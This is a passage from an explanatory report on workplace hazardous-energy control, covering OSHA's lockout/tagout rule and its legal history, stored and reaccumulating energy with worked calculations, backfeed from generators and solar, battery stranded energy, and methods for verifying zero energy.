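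Keller and Heckman's *Why Did OSHA Propose to Remove the Principle of "Unexpected Energization"?* argues that the change would burden employers. The law firm estimates that employers already rely on control circuits for tens of thousands of machines, including die cutters and injection molding machines. It says Nucor's variance took two years, which would make it unworkable to get individual variances for all of these machines.

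### What the failure rates leave out

Engineers calculate the hourly failure rates for the five performance levels from component data, and the rates cover random breakdowns. They don't include programming errors, because ISO 13849-1 addresses design and software mistakes through requirements for how engineers develop and check the system. The rates also don't account for a mechanic taping a spare magnet to a gate switch to keep the machine running with the gate open.

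Even a very reliable circuit may control only part of the energy. A level e gate on the case packer might reliably stop the motors but not hold up the 200-kilogram platform. In 2019 OSHA asked employers what other devices they needed when a control circuit only prevented the machine from starting.

Locks also let a crew keep track of its members. If three workers each put a lock on the disconnect switch, the machine cannot start until all three have removed their locks. A simple gate switch registers only whether the gate is closed. If one worker leaves and shuts the gate with another still inside, the circuit may permit a restart. Nucor's lockbox dealt with this problem.

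Adele Abrams, a lawyer and safety professional who has handled hundreds of workplace fatality investigations, told 3E about a near-fatal accident with a computer-based lockout system. A contractor and the company that hired it misunderstood each other about the shutdown procedure. When a crew powered down a computer, equipment that the workers believed they had isolated came back on while an electrician was working on it. Abrams says many safety professionals are wary of relying too heavily on computerized controls. Abrams still wants OSHA to revise the rule and thinks employers should not need a variance to use well-established technology such as laser guarding.

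Unions have argued for physical lockout since before the rule existed. In a 1979 petition, the United Auto Workers warned that equipment could cycle unexpectedly while someone was working on it. The AFL-CIO, the United Steelworkers and the Allied Industrial Workers backed the petition. It is too old to be a judgment on today's monitored circuits, but the same concern still has to be addressed for any circuit that leaves the supply connected.

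Someone could also tamper with networked controls remotely. In 2019, OSHA asked about malware in robots and whether a damaged component could create a hazard while the system still signaled that conditions were safe. A padlock on a disconnect switch has neither problem, but the switch itself can fail, which is one reason workers test the machine after locking it.

The evidence for alternative methods is strongest for short, frequent tasks at the edge of a machine, where people are most tempted to skip lockout, and weakest for jobs in which someone climbs inside the machine or takes it apart. OSHA made a similar distinction in 2019. It believed employers typically used control circuits for tasks, such as machine setup, that go beyond minor servicing but don't require extensive disassembly or entry into places that are hard to leave quickly. It was still asking for data on how well the methods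 worked.

### The dispute over "unexpected" start-up

The legal argument has turned largely on one word. OSHA's rule covers start-ups that are "unexpected," but it does not define the word.

OSHA inspectors cited General Motors after seeing workers service three machines that were still connected to their power supplies. Workers reached the machines through interlocked gates, which shut the machines down when opened. Restarting took eight to twelve steps, and sounds, lights or the presence of coworkers would have alerted anyone inside. GM challenged the citations and won before a judge. The Occupational Safety and Health Review Commission, an independent agency that decides such challenges, agreed with the judge in *Secretary of Labor v. General Motors Corporation, Delco Chassis Division* (1995). It held that the rule covers only machines whose start-up would be unexpected to employees.

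The Labor Department appealed, arguing that "unexpected" meant any start-up that the worker had not planned. In *Reich v. General Motors Corporation* (1996), the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Sixth Circuit rejected that reading. It held that the word implies surprise, and that a worker who has enough warning to get out is not surprised. The court added that the department could change the rule if it wanted broader coverage.

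The decision exempted some machines from the lockout rule, provided that their warnings give workers enough time to escape. It did not make control circuits count as isolating devices. Workers' safety on the exempt machines therefore depends on noticing the warning and being able to move. Someone lying under a press with one arm in the mechanism may hear the alarm and still be unable to get out.

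OSHA gave its inspectors 11 factors for deciding whether a warning system was adequate. Meanwhile, employers tried to extend the principle. Keller and Heckman describe a 2015 case in which ALRO Steel locked the controls instead of the disconnects while workers changed the blades on two band saws. OSHA's expert testified about how such circuits can fail but had not inspected the saws or studied their wiring diagrams. The company's expert had studied the diagrams. The judge found that failed contacts would most likely stay open, leaving the saws off. If the contacts stuck closed, the saws would keep running and the operator would know not to begin changing the blades. ALRO won, but the ruling set no precedent. Its reasoning is persuasive for those two saws but offers little guidance on machines with more complicated wiring.

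In October 2016, OSHA proposed to delete "unexpected" from the rule. It argued that the GM decisions had forced it to assess warning systems case by case, which left employers unsure when the rule applied. Keller and Heckman suspect that the ALRO case prompted the proposal. OSHA (2019) reported about 150 comments against the change and seven in favor. *OSHA Announces Lockout/Tagout and Standards Improvement Project Developments* (Duvall and Williams, 2019) reports that many opponents said technological advances had complicated the issue. OSHA dropped the proposal on May 14, 2019, saying it would consider the question further. Six days later, it published its request for information on control circuits and robots.

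### The 2024 industry standard and OSHA's planned rule

The industry standard has changed faster than the law. ANSI reaffirmed the 1982 edition of ANSI Z244.1 unchanged in 1988 and 1992. The 2016 edition kept lockout as the primary method but allowed alternatives if employers first justified them and assessed their risks.

In December 2024, the American Society of Safety Professionals, which now publishes the standard, announced a new edition and complained that government regulations were slow to change and often out of date (ASSP, 2024). ANSI says the new edition makes alternative methods a "co-equal choice" with lockout and tagout. It also covers cybersecurity, fault warnings and machines divided into separate zones.

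Under the 2024 edition, employers must still use lockout if nobody has completed a risk assessment, or if the tasks or hazards are unknown. This makes the survey of energy sources even more important, because if the surveyor misses a source, the employer may choose a control circuit based on a risk assessment that omits that source.

OSHA now plans to follow, and its regulatory agenda of July 3, 2026, set a target of November 2026 for a proposed rule, according to Safety+Health's *Trump administration issues latest regulatory agenda*. The rule would probably allow some computer-based controls. SAFTENG's *OSHA Plans to submit another NPRM for LOTO in November*, a post on a safety-engineering website, reproduces the agenda entry. In the entry, OSHA classifies the change as deregulatory, argues that the current rule "significantly and unjustifiably impedes technological innovation," and lists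 the risks, costs and benefits as still under development.

As of early December 2026, there was no sign that OSHA had published the proposal. Even when it does, employers' duties will not change until a final rule takes effect. A new ANSI standard does not automatically create a federal obligation either, according to Occupational Health & Safety's *Regulatory Updates in 2027* (2026). For now, employers can rely on a monitored circuit for work outside the existing exceptions only if they have a variance like Nucor's or a machine that fits the GM ruling.

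## Energy that remains or returns after shutdown

A lock on an energy isolating device keeps new energy out of a machine but does not remove the energy already inside. A falling weight, a discharging capacitor or a piston moved by trapped air can still kill a worker who has locked every device correctly. OSHA therefore counts a machine as "energized" if it contains stored or residual energy, even when it is cut off from every supply.

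In one of the 59 accidents that NIOSH selected in 1983, a worker turned off the power to a packaging machine and tried to clear a jam. Hydraulic pressure left in the machine activated its holding device and injured the worker.

How workers deal with stored energy depends on its type. They can discharge a capacitor or vent a tank, but they can only wait for hot metal to cool. Gravity is always present, so they have to lower a raised part or support it.

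### How much energy a stopped machine can hold

The figures below are illustrative. They describe a slightly different model from the case packer surveyed earlier, with a lighter platform that rises higher and a compressed-air tank inside the frame.

| Where the energy is | Formula | Size | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capacitors in the motor drive | ½CV² | 3,000 microfarads at 650 volts | 634 joules |
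| Raised platform | mgh | 150 kg, raised 1.2 m | About 1,770 joules |
| Air tank | p₁V ln(p₁/p₀) − (p₁ − p₀)V | 50 litres at 7 bar (about 100 psi) | Up to about 48,000 joules |

In the first formula, C is the capacitance in farads and V is the voltage. Energy rises with the square of the voltage, so doubling the voltage quadruples the energy. In the second, m is the mass, g is the acceleration due to gravity (9.81 m/s²) and h is the height the platform can fall.

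For the tank, V is the volume, p₁ the pressure inside and p₀ the pressure of the atmosphere. A gauge shows pressure above atmospheric, so a reading of 7 bar means p₁ is 8 bar. The first term is the work the air can do if it expands slowly at a constant temperature, about 83,000 joules here. The second is the 35,000 joules it uses to push back the atmosphere. Air that suddenly escapes cools and does less work, about 28,000 joules.

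The capacitors hold the least energy of the three. The platform holds almost three times as much as the capacitors, and the air tank can yield about 76 times as much as they do. An electrician who discharged only the capacitors would remove little more than 1 percent of the total.

The number of joules is a poor way to compare the danger of different types of energy. A 1 kg wrench that falls 2.5 cm delivers about a quarter of a joule and will barely hurt. US electrical safety rules start to treat a capacitor charged to 400 volts as hazardous when it stores the same amount of energy.

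### Capacitors

A motor drive converts the incoming alternating current to direct current and uses capacitors to smooth it. The capacitors stay charged when someone opens the disconnect switch.

The usual US reference for how much charge is dangerous is NFPA 70E, the National Fire Protection Association's standard for electrical safety at work. SLAC's *Hazardous Energy Thresholds* (2025) summarizes the limits in the 2024 edition:

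| Voltage | Hazardous if the stored energy is more than |
|---|---|
| Below 100 volts | 100 joules |
| 100 volts or more, but below 400 | 1 joule |
| 400 volts or more | 0.25 joules |

The packer's 634 joules at 650 volts is about 2,500 times the limit. SLAC's lockout survey still uses an older 10-joule limit, which would not count a small capacitor at high voltage as hazardous, though these limits do. In an August 2024 draft for the 2027 edition, NFPA kept the three limits and added others for very large capacitors. Above 100 joules at any voltage, the bang of a discharge can damage hearing. Above 122,000 joules, a fast enough discharge can collapse a lung.

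Manufacturers often connect a bleed resistor across a capacitor's terminals to drain it after shutdown. The voltage falls quickly at first and then more slowly, according to the formula:

V(t) = V₀e^(−t/RC)

Here V₀ is the starting voltage, t the time in seconds and R the resistance in ohms. Rearranging it gives the waiting time:

t = RC ln(V₀/V)

If the packer has a 20,000-ohm bleed resistor, RC is 20,000 × 0.003, or 60 seconds. The voltage takes 60 × ln(13), or about 154 seconds, to fall from 650 to 50 volts, when the capacitors hold less than 4 joules. They drop below NFPA's limits earlier, at about 112 seconds, when the voltage falls below 100 and the remaining 15 joules no longer count as hazardous.

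A wait of 154 seconds is longer than the National Electrical Code allows for capacitors rated at up to 1,000 volts, which must fall to 50 volts within one minute of disconnection (Phillips, 2020, *Beware the Hazards That Lurketh*). Capacitors rated above 1,000 volts have five minutes. The packer would need a resistor of about 7,800 ohms to meet the one-minute limit. However, the Code's article on capacitors excludes those that are part of other equipment, such as a drive, so workers need to follow the drive manufacturer's waiting time.

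The calculation applies only if the resistor works. The resistor gives off about 21 watts of heat whenever the machine is running, and years of heat can burn it out or loosen its connections. If it fails, the capacitors lose charge only through slow leakage, which may take hours or days. After 154 seconds they would still be close to 650 volts. The worker outside the cabinet would have no warning, because the drive's display goes dark whether or not the resistor works.

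A worker therefore has to measure the voltage after the wait. If the capacitors are still charged, a qualified person can discharge them by hand. "Hard grounding" connects the terminals through a conductor with very little resistance, which can cause a violent spark. "Soft grounding" uses a power resistor to limit the current. A 100-ohm resistor would limit the packer's initial current to 6.5 amps and reduce the voltage to 50 volts in less than a second. NFPA requires soft grounding above 1,000 joules. It also calls for a written procedure that gives the amount of energy, the wait before anyone opens the enclosure, the test for voltage and what to do if a charge remains.

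### Air, oil and vacuum

Closing and locking the air valve on the packer traps the air in the tank. Workers release it by opening a vent on the machine's side of the valve until the pressure falls to atmospheric. Some lockable valves vent this air automatically when they close.

A single vent may not release all the air. Many cylinders have a control valve that closes when the power goes off, to hold the piston in place. Air then stays trapped on both sides of the piston, even though a gauge at the inlet reads zero. Each trapped section needs its own vent, but if a worker vents one side first, the air on the other side can drive the piston across. As with the packer's platform, the pin or block has to be in place before anyone vents the air.

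Hydraulic oil hardly compresses, so it stores little energy. The danger comes from whatever keeps it under pressure, often a raised load or an accumulator (a vessel in which compressed gas pushes on the oil). A worker who loosens a hose fitting under a raised load may be hit by a jet of oil and then by the falling load. Before anyone loosens a fitting, the load needs a support and the accumulator needs to be drained back to the oil tank.

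NIOSH's list of stored energy also includes pressure below atmospheric. A lifting device that grips with suction cups will drop its load when air leaks in, even if nobody touches the controls.

### Springs, raised weights and moving parts

A spring stores ½kx² joules, where k is its stiffness and x is how far it has moved from its relaxed length. This equals half the force multiplied by the distance, so if one of the packer's folding-arm springs pulls with 70 pounds of force after stretching 10 cm, it holds about 16 joules. That is a small amount of energy, but the spring can transfer all of it to a narrow metal arm in a fraction of a second.

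Workers can use a tool to release a spring in a controlled way, or they can pin it in place. In NIOSH's example of replacing a car's suspension spring, mechanics normally restrain the spring and put blocks under the car, so both the spring and the car's weight remain dangerous throughout the job.

Machine parts can act like springs even if they weren't designed to. When a conveyor jams, the motor may stretch the belt or twist a shaft before it stops. One of OSHA's examples of hazardous energy is a jammed conveyor that suddenly releases and crushes the worker trying to clear it. Before freeing a jam, workers need to relieve the tension or restrain the part that will move.

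The packer's platform would fall 1.2 m in about half a second, too fast for most people to get clear. The best solution is to lower it onto its stop, where it can't fall any further. If the job requires the platform to stay up, a steel pin or block has to carry its weight and should fit closely underneath. If the platform falls through a 10 cm gap and the pin stops it within 5 mm, the average force on the pin is 21 times the platform's weight.

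Workers can also add energy. NIOSH notes that a worker who climbs on mechanical linkages may be heavy enough to move them. A survey of the empty machine would not reveal this hazard, but a pin through the linkage controls it.

A spinning part stores ½Iω² joules, where I is its moment of inertia and ω is its speed in radians per second. The moment of inertia depends on the part's mass and how far that mass lies from the axis. A 100 kg solid flywheel with a radius of 30 cm holds about 8,900 joules at 600 revolutions per minute, and a quarter of that at half the speed. With light friction, it could take three minutes to stop. Blades that were still turning after lockout have injured people.

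Some machines brake electrically, so they stop within seconds when an operator presses stop but coast for minutes if someone cuts the power at the disconnect first. The orderly shutdown in step 2 of OSHA's sequence avoids this. SLAC forbids workers to slow a part with their bodies. They must let it stop by itself, then block or brace anything that could still move. For instance, an unbalanced rotor may turn under its own weight when someone removes a belt.

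### Heat and trapped chemicals

No switch or valve can isolate the heat in a part that is already hot. According to NIOSH, temperatures above 45°C (113°F) or below 4°C (39°F) harm human tissue, so workers have to wait for the part to reach a tolerable temperature or wear protective gear.

A hot object loses heat more slowly as it approaches room temperature. The formula is the same as for a capacitor, with temperature difference in place of voltage. If the packer's glue starts at 177°C (350°F) in a 20°C room and the glue unit has a time constant of one hour, the glue will take about an hour and 50 minutes to cool to 45°C. Five kilograms of glue would give off roughly 1.3 million joules in that time, far more than the air tank could release. Most of this heat escapes harmlessly through the casing, but a worker could be injured by touching the unit or by opening a hose while the glue is still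 under pressure.

Cooling a glue unit first can also be the wrong choice, because glue that sets inside a hose may block it and hide the pressure behind the plug. The procedure may therefore require workers to release the pressure while the glue is hot, wearing gloves and a face shield, and only then let it cool.

Chemicals left in pipes and vessels can burn, poison or react. Workers drain them, flush the pipe with a compatible liquid or gas, and close off the connection with a solid plate if more could flow in. The right method depends on the substance, because water makes some residues harmless but reacts violently with others. NIOSH left methods for chemical hazards out of its guidelines because of their complexity.

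Locking valves closed can make a chemical hazard worse. Hydrogen peroxide slowly breaks down into water and oxygen, and closed valves at both ends of a pipe trap the oxygen. If 68 grams of peroxide break down in a section with one litre of free space, the oxygen alone reaches about 24 bar at room temperature. The pipe must have a vent or be empty before anyone closes both valves.

### Energy that comes back

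In the peroxide example, a gauge might read zero when the worker checks it and show a dangerous pressure an hour later. This return of stored energy to a dangerous level after its release is called reaccumulation. Because it can happen, step 5 of OSHA's sequence can require workers to keep checking until the job is done.

A common cause of energy returning after shutdown is a valve that does not seal. SAFTENG's *Understanding 1910.147(d)(5)(ii) (Reaccumulation of Energy)* describes a closed air valve that "bleeds by," so pressure builds up again on the side where people are working. This can happen even when the valve is locked in the closed position.

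The less space the leaking air has to fill, the sooner the pressure becomes dangerous. If a valve leaks one litre of air a minute, measured at atmospheric pressure, into the packer's 50-litre tank, the pressure takes about 100 minutes to reach 2 bar. If the same leak feeds half a litre of hose and cylinder, it takes one minute. At 2 bar, a piston 10 cm across pushes with a force equal to the weight of about 160 kg. The rule sets no interval for repeating the test, but an hourly check would be far too infrequent for the smaller space.

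An open vent controls pressure from a leaking valve better than repeated checks do, because the leaked air escapes before the pressure can rise. NIOSH recommends continuous bleeding wherever energy could build up, with monitoring if necessary. On more dangerous lines, workers can close two valves and open a vent between them, so anything that passes the first valve goes out through the vent. They still have to make sure that ice or dirt doesn't block the vent.

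Steam that returns after shutdown brings heat as well as pressure. In a letter answering a company's question about a steam plant, OSHA (2007) applied the requirement for continued verification to work in steam pits.

A large capacitor may regain some of its voltage after a brief discharge, as charge left in its insulating layer moves back to the plates. Workers prevent this by leaving a conductor across the terminals until the job is done. A permanent-magnet motor acts as a generator when its shaft turns, so a mechanic who rotates the shaft by hand, or a draft that turns a fan, can put voltage on cables that an electrician has just tested.

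### Backfeed from generators and solar panels

Backfeed is electricity that reaches a circuit from a side where workers don't expect a supply. It looks like reaccumulation to the person holding the cable, but it comes from a live energy source that the survey should have listed. Workers should isolate and lock that source, since repeated testing alone may give no warning before the source comes on.

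A lockout can cause a standby generator to start. Many sites have an automatic switch that detects a loss of grid power, starts the generator and transfers the building to it. If a worker locks out the grid supply upstream of that switch, the system reacts as it would to a power cut, and the machine may be live again within seconds. Locking out a disconnect between the automatic switch and the machine cuts off both supplies. Battery-powered backup units for computers and controls create the same problem with no delay.

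Transformers pass power in both directions. A machine may use one to turn 480 volts into 120 volts for its controls. If a technician plugs a 120-volt test supply into the control circuit, the transformer can put 480 volts on terminals that workers believe are dead. In the same way, a household generator wired into a building without a transfer switch can send thousands of volts into the street power line, where a repair crew may be working.

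Solar panels produce voltage whenever light falls on them. An inverter converts their direct current for use in the building, and inverters that depend on the grid are designed to stop when the grid goes down. Opening a switch on the building's side therefore usually makes that side safe, but the cables from the roof to the inverter stay live in daylight. Opening a switch on the roof cuts off the cables below it, but those above it stay live. Systems with batteries may also keep feeding the building. *NFPA 70E 2027 Major Changes Webinar*, a course page from the training company Brainfiller, lists a new article on safe work with solar power systems among the 2027 edition's changes.

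### Batteries and stranded energy

Opening a switch disconnects a battery from the machine, but the battery's terminals stay live because its energy source is inside it. According to NFPA's 2024 draft, ordinary lockout does not directly apply to batteries because they are always energized. Completely discharging a battery can damage it, endanger the worker, or both, and SLAC says batteries generally can't be made electrically safe this way.

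The draft sets out a procedure called sectionalizing. Workers disconnect the battery from everything it powers and lock out its charger. They then remove the links between groups of cells in a planned order and secure the links so nobody can put them back. An 800-volt battery might become eight sections of 100 volts or sixteen of 50. The total energy is the same, but a worker can no longer touch 800 volts. NFPA calls the result a "lower risk work condition." Each section can still deliver a large current through a dropped wrench, so workers need insulated tools even at 50 volts.

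Sectionalizing depends on an intact battery and an accurate drawing of it, and neither may be available after a serious car crash. The energy that stays in a damaged battery is called stranded energy. The National Transportation Safety Board's *Safety Risks to Emergency Responders from Lithium-Ion Battery Fires in Electric Vehicles* identifies two dangers from it. Rescuers can get a shock from exposed high-voltage parts, and damaged cells can overheat uncontrollably and catch fire again.

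Electric cars have a disconnect that separates the battery from the motor and the rest of the vehicle. It protects rescuers who cut into the bodywork, but it doesn't remove any charge from the cells. If a crash has crushed some of them, current can flow inside the cells, where no switch can interrupt it. A 60-kilowatt-hour battery at half charge holds 108 million joules, more than 2,000 times the energy in the packer's air tank.

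Firehouse's *NTSB Report Addresses Safety Issues Related to Lithium-Ion Battery Fires* (2021) describes the NTSB's investigation of four electric vehicle fires, three of which followed severe high-speed crashes. All three crash-damaged batteries reignited after firefighters had put the fires out. Three crashes are too few to estimate how often this happens, but they show that a battery with no visible flames may still be dangerous.

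*What If That Burning Car Has a Lithium-Ion Battery?*, a National Volunteer Fire Council article on the NTSB's findings, says responders had no way to remove the energy from a damaged high-voltage battery except to let it burn itself out. The advice for storing the wreck was to keep 50 feet clear on all sides, which takes up nearly a fifth of an acre per car. The council called this impractical if not impossible in most tow yards.

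Much depends on what the manufacturer tells first responders. The NTSB recommended that NHTSA, the federal car-safety agency, consider whether a manufacturer provides an emergency response guide when scoring new cars for safety. NHTSA (2021) restated that recommendation in its reply to the NTSB.

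## Checking that the energy is gone

In the last of OSHA's six steps, an authorized employee must test the machine before starting work. By then, every isolating device on the list is locked and the stored energy should be gone. The test is a separate step because the list may have missed an energy source, or an isolating device may not have worked when somebody moved its handle. For example, a blade inside a disconnect switch can come off its linkage and stay closed while the handle points to "off."

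In a 2012 letter to a safety consultant, OSHA said that verification has two parts. The authorized employee walks to each isolation point and confirms that the earlier steps took place. The employee also takes an "affirmative step" to find out whether those steps worked, usually by trying to start the machine or using a test instrument.

The walk covers only the sources on the list, so it can't reveal one that the list omits, but testing the machine can. In the earlier example of a label printer powered from a lighting circuit, a worker who checks every lock will find nothing wrong. Testing the printer's terminals before touching them will reveal the unlisted live supply.

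### Energized until shown otherwise

Until the test is complete, workers have to assume that the machine is live. *Selection and use of work practices* (Code of Federal Regulations, 2022), the federal rule on electrical work, treats even disconnected parts as energized if nobody has locked or tagged them out. Another part of the Code of Federal Regulations (2015) treats electric lines and equipment as energized until workers have de-energized them by the prescribed procedure. SLAC applies the same rule to any equipment that is connected to an energy source, or may contain stored energy, until someone has verified that it is safe. The laboratory exempts equipment once a qualified person has confirmed that it is not connected to an energy source and cannot store energy.

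A machine counts as energized until a test shows that it isn't, so work can't start if the meter's battery is flat or the pipe has no point at which to check the pressure. Whoever does the test also counts as working on live equipment until the test is finished, and needs the protective gear for that.

### Trying to start the machine

The simplest test is to press the start button. Everyone has to stand clear first, because the machine may start. Afterwards the worker returns the controls to "off" or neutral, as SLAC requires, because a switch left on could start the machine as soon as someone restores the power.

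A machine that doesn't start when the worker presses the start button may still have power. An open guard, a pressed emergency stop, a tripped overload relay or a sensor that hasn't detected the next box will keep it from starting. Before trying to start the machine, the worker needs to close the guards, reset the emergency stops and clear any faults. Starting the machine with the same button shortly before the lockout helps, since it shows that the button works. A jammed machine won't move even with power, so OSHA recommends using a test instrument in that case.

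A rough calculation with invented figures shows how much an interlock can matter. If a crew locks the wrong switch once in 200 jobs, and the guard is open during one start attempt in five, a fifth of those mistakes will go undetected because the interlock keeps the machine from starting. The crew will begin work on a live machine about once in 1,000 jobs, each time after a test that seemed to confirm the power was off.

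Even a well-run start attempt tests only the energy that the start button controls, which on the case packer is one of seven sources.

| Source | Does pressing start test it? | A more direct test |
|---|---|---|
| Main supply | Yes, if nothing else blocks the start | Measure the voltage inside the cabinet |
| Compressed air | No, because the cylinder valves need an electrical signal to open | Open a vent on each section that could trap air |
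| Hot-glue unit | No, it has its own supply | Measure its voltage, pressure and temperature |
| Raised platform | No | Rest it on its pin, vent the cylinder and watch for movement |
| Springs in the folding arms | No | Inspect the pin in each arm |
| Capacitors in the motor drive | No | Measure the DC voltage at the drive |
| Conveyors on either side | No, they have their own controls | Try each conveyor's start button, then measure the voltage |

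The worker can also test the wrong machine. If two identical packers stand side by side, someone might correctly lock out the left one and test it by pressing its start button, see nothing happen, and then climb into the right one. Testing at the place where the work will happen guards against this mistake.

### Testing for voltage

Wires can still be live when a machine fails to start, because an open contactor still has a live supply side. The federal electrical rule therefore requires a qualified person to try the controls, or otherwise verify that the equipment can't restart, and then to test every part that workers could touch. The test must cover backfeed and any voltage that nearby live cables induce in a disconnected one. OSHA generally does not accept a test at another point on the circuit, because it would not protect someone who had disconnected the wrong circuit or was about to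 work on the wrong one.

On a three-phase supply, the electrician takes six readings, one between each pair of conductors and one from each conductor to ground. The readings to ground are needed because one pole of a disconnect switch may stay closed, and the windings of the stopped motor then connect that conductor to the other two. All three motor terminals sit at about 277 volts to ground, but a meter between any two of them reads zero. The electrician also needs the readings between conductors, because a poor ground connection can make a live conductor seem dead.

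The meter may be faulty too. Electricians guard against this with a "live-dead-live" test, in which they measure a source they know to be live, then the circuit they intend to work on, then the known source again. The first measurement shows that the meter works, and the last shows that it did not fail in between, through a blown fuse or a broken lead. Federal rules require these meter checks only above 600 volts. NFPA 70E requires them before and after each test and sets no voltage threshold, according to *OSHA Replies to Question on Verification for Zero Energy State*, an article from the training company e-Hazard.

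Some testers are poor at detecting low voltages even when they work as designed. Fluke's *Part 1 electrical testing safety preparing for absence of voltage testing* warns that the lights on solenoid testers, an older type that vibrates when it senses voltage, go out at about 30 volts. According to the article, that is too low to stop the heart, but the jolt could throw someone against a more dangerous part. The writer once touched a circuit with a control transformer after a tester gave no indication, and received a shock. The fault is real, though Fluke sells the newer electronic testers that the article recommends.

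A working meter can also give a false reading if it is on the wrong setting. The packer's capacitors hold about 680 volts DC, and a meter set to AC may show almost nothing across them. Checking the meter on a wall outlet before and after would not reveal the mistake, because the outlet supplies AC. The known source should supply the same type of voltage the electrician is testing for. The meter also has to be connected in the right place. The drive's rectifier lets current flow only from the supply to the capacitors, so the incoming terminals can read zero while the capacitors are fully charged.

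### Permanently mounted testers

To test for voltage by hand, an electrician has to open the cabinet and put probes on parts that may be live. OHS (2021) reports that some companies began to require this test even for purely mechanical work, then realized it greatly increased electricians' exposure to electricity. It also slowed simple jobs, because a mechanic had to wait for an electrician. One response was to mount voltage indicator lights on the outside of the cabinet.

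In its 2012 letter, OSHA refused to accept this kind of indicator as verification. The device's lights were wired to each phase at the disconnect switch and came on when that phase was live. OSHA said the device could serve only as a redundant sign that the switch was open. A dark light is weak evidence that the conductor is dead, because the light may have failed.

An absence-of-voltage tester avoids this weakness by turning on a green light only when it has confirmed that no voltage is present. When a worker presses its button, the device checks itself against an internal voltage source, confirms that its leads are still attached to the conductors, measures their voltage and then checks itself again. If any step fails, for example because of a dead battery or a loose lead, the light stays off and workers treat the cabinet as live. NFPA 70E has accepted these devices in place of a handheld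 meter since its 2018 edition, provided that they test each conductor against the others and against ground at the point of work. OSHA's letter is older and covers only indicator lights.

These testers measure only the conductors they are wired to. A tester on the packer's main supply would not show whether the glue unit, the conveyors or the capacitors behind the rectifier were still energized.

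### The European sequence

EN 50110-1, the European standard for operating electrical installations, sets out five steps for making an installation safe to work on. German electricians learn them as the "five safety rules."

1. Disconnect the installation completely.
2. Secure it against reconnection.
3. Verify that it is dead.
4. Earth (ground) the conductors and short-circuit them.
5. Protect workers from nearby parts that are still live.

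The first three steps correspond closely to isolation, lockout and verification in the United States. The fourth protects workers if the first two fail later. If someone reconnects the supply, or a generator starts, the current flows through the short circuit and should trip the protection instead of raising the conductors to full voltage. On low-voltage installations, the standard requires this step only where there is a risk of the conductors becoming live again.

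Earthing has to come after verification because connecting a live conductor to earth can cause an explosive arc. The fifth step is needed because an electrician may correctly isolate one circuit in a cabinet and still touch a live one beside it, a hazard that testing the isolated circuit would not reveal.

### Gauges, vents and movement

Pressure gauges are more reliable for detecting pressure than for confirming that it is gone. UKOPA's *Safe Isolations of Plant and Equipment* (2004), a consultation draft of British guidance, says that gauges are normally accurate only over the middle of their range. A gauge that reads up to 100 bar, with an error of 1 percent of full scale, could point to zero with 1 bar still in the vessel. That pressure pushes on a cover 30 cm across with a force equal to the weight of about 720 kg. The draft suggests using a second gauge with a lower range and testing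 gauges against a pressure source before relying on them.

A gauge can also be cut off from the pressure it is meant to measure. Many gauges have their own small valve so that a fitter can replace them while the plant is running. If somebody closes that valve and bleeds the gauge, it will read zero whatever the pressure in the pipe.

For this reason, the draft tells workers to check an open vent before they break into a system. But if nothing comes out, the pipe may be empty or the vent may be blocked. Debris and thick liquids can plug narrow drain lines, and some mixtures of hydrocarbons and water form hydrates, ice-like solids that block valves and pipes. When hydrates melt, they can release the pressure trapped behind them. A vent that hisses and then stops is better evidence than one that was silent from the start, but workers may still have to flush the line to prove it is clear.

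A gas test can miss gas that is still in a tank. A heavy gas collects at the bottom and a light one at the top, so a large tank may need samples from the top, middle and bottom. Some detectors work by burning a little of the gas, which needs oxygen, so they can read zero in a tank purged with nitrogen even when flammable gas remains.

Watching for movement is useful for parts that coast, drift or creep, such as a fan that a draft keeps turning, but it is of little use for weights and springs held in place. To test the pin under the packer's platform, workers can stand clear, lower the platform onto the pin and vent the lifting cylinder. If the platform doesn't move as the air escapes, the pin is carrying the weight.

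### Blinds, valves and bleeds

Verification is hardest where the work involves opening a pipe, because a valve that looks closed may leak. The main British guide is HSE's *The safe isolation of plant and equipment* (2006), usually known as HSG253. HSE is the Health and Safety Executive, Britain's workplace safety regulator, and it wrote the guide mainly for oil, gas and chemical plants. The guide grades isolation by how far workers can trust it:

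- Positive isolation separates the plant completely. Workers remove a section of pipe or bolt a solid plate, called a blind or spade, between two flanges.
- Proved isolation relies on closed valves, with a bleed point through which workers can check that they are holding.
- Non-proved isolation relies on one or two closed valves with no means of checking them.

To choose a grade, planners first rate the pipe's size and pressure, then the number of people at risk and the chance that a release would spread. The two ratings combine into an "outcome factor" from A (worst) to C. A table then matches that factor with the danger of the substance, from category 1 (very toxic, for example) to category 5 (harmless). Hall's *Key aspects of HS(G) 253*, a set of slides by an HSE mechanical inspector, works through five jobs:

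| Job | Substance category | Outcome factor | Minimum isolation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Water main, two fitters | 5 | C | Non-proved |
| Steam main, 4 inches across, at 12 bar, two fitters | 2 | C | Proved |
| Liquefied petroleum gas, 25 mm pipe | 2 | C | Proved |
| Liquefied petroleum gas, 75 mm pipe, people off site at risk | 2 | B | Positive |
| Toxic gas, 450 mm pipe at 0.3 bar, people off site at risk | 1 | B | Positive |

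For a category 1 or 2 substance with outcome factor A, the table gives no grade of isolation, and Hall advises planners to look for another way to do the job. If people will enter a confined space, they need a spade or a physical disconnection, whatever grade the table gives.

### Proving each valve

Proved isolation usually takes the form of double block and bleed, the pair of closed valves with a vent between them described earlier. Manufacturers also use the term for a single valve with two seals. Offshore Norge's *Recommended practice for isolation when working on hydrocarbon systems* uses "double barrier and bleed" instead because the older term can be misunderstood.

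If both valves are closed and nothing reaches the work site, at least one is holding, but the other may be leaking badly. The crew would then have only one barrier while believing it had two. The UKOPA draft therefore calls for workers to prove each valve separately, at the highest pressure they expect during the job and, where possible, in the direction in which the pressure will push. One way to do this is as follows:

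1. Close the valve nearer the work while the line is still at full pressure. Vent the plant beyond it, close the vent and watch for the pressure to rise again. If it doesn't, this valve is holding.
2. Close the valve nearer the supply, then open the bleed to empty the space between the two valves.
3. Close the bleed and watch the pressure in that space. If it doesn't rise, the second valve is holding too.

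The pressure in the test has to be realistic because some valves seal better when the fluid pushes hard against them. A leak is also easier to detect when it flows into a small volume. If the space between the valves holds two litres and its pressure rises by 0.5 bar in ten minutes, the valve is leaking 2 × 0.5 ÷ 10, or 0.1 litres a minute, measured at atmospheric pressure. The same leak into a 200-litre vessel would raise the pressure by only 0.005 bar in that time, which most gauges would not show.

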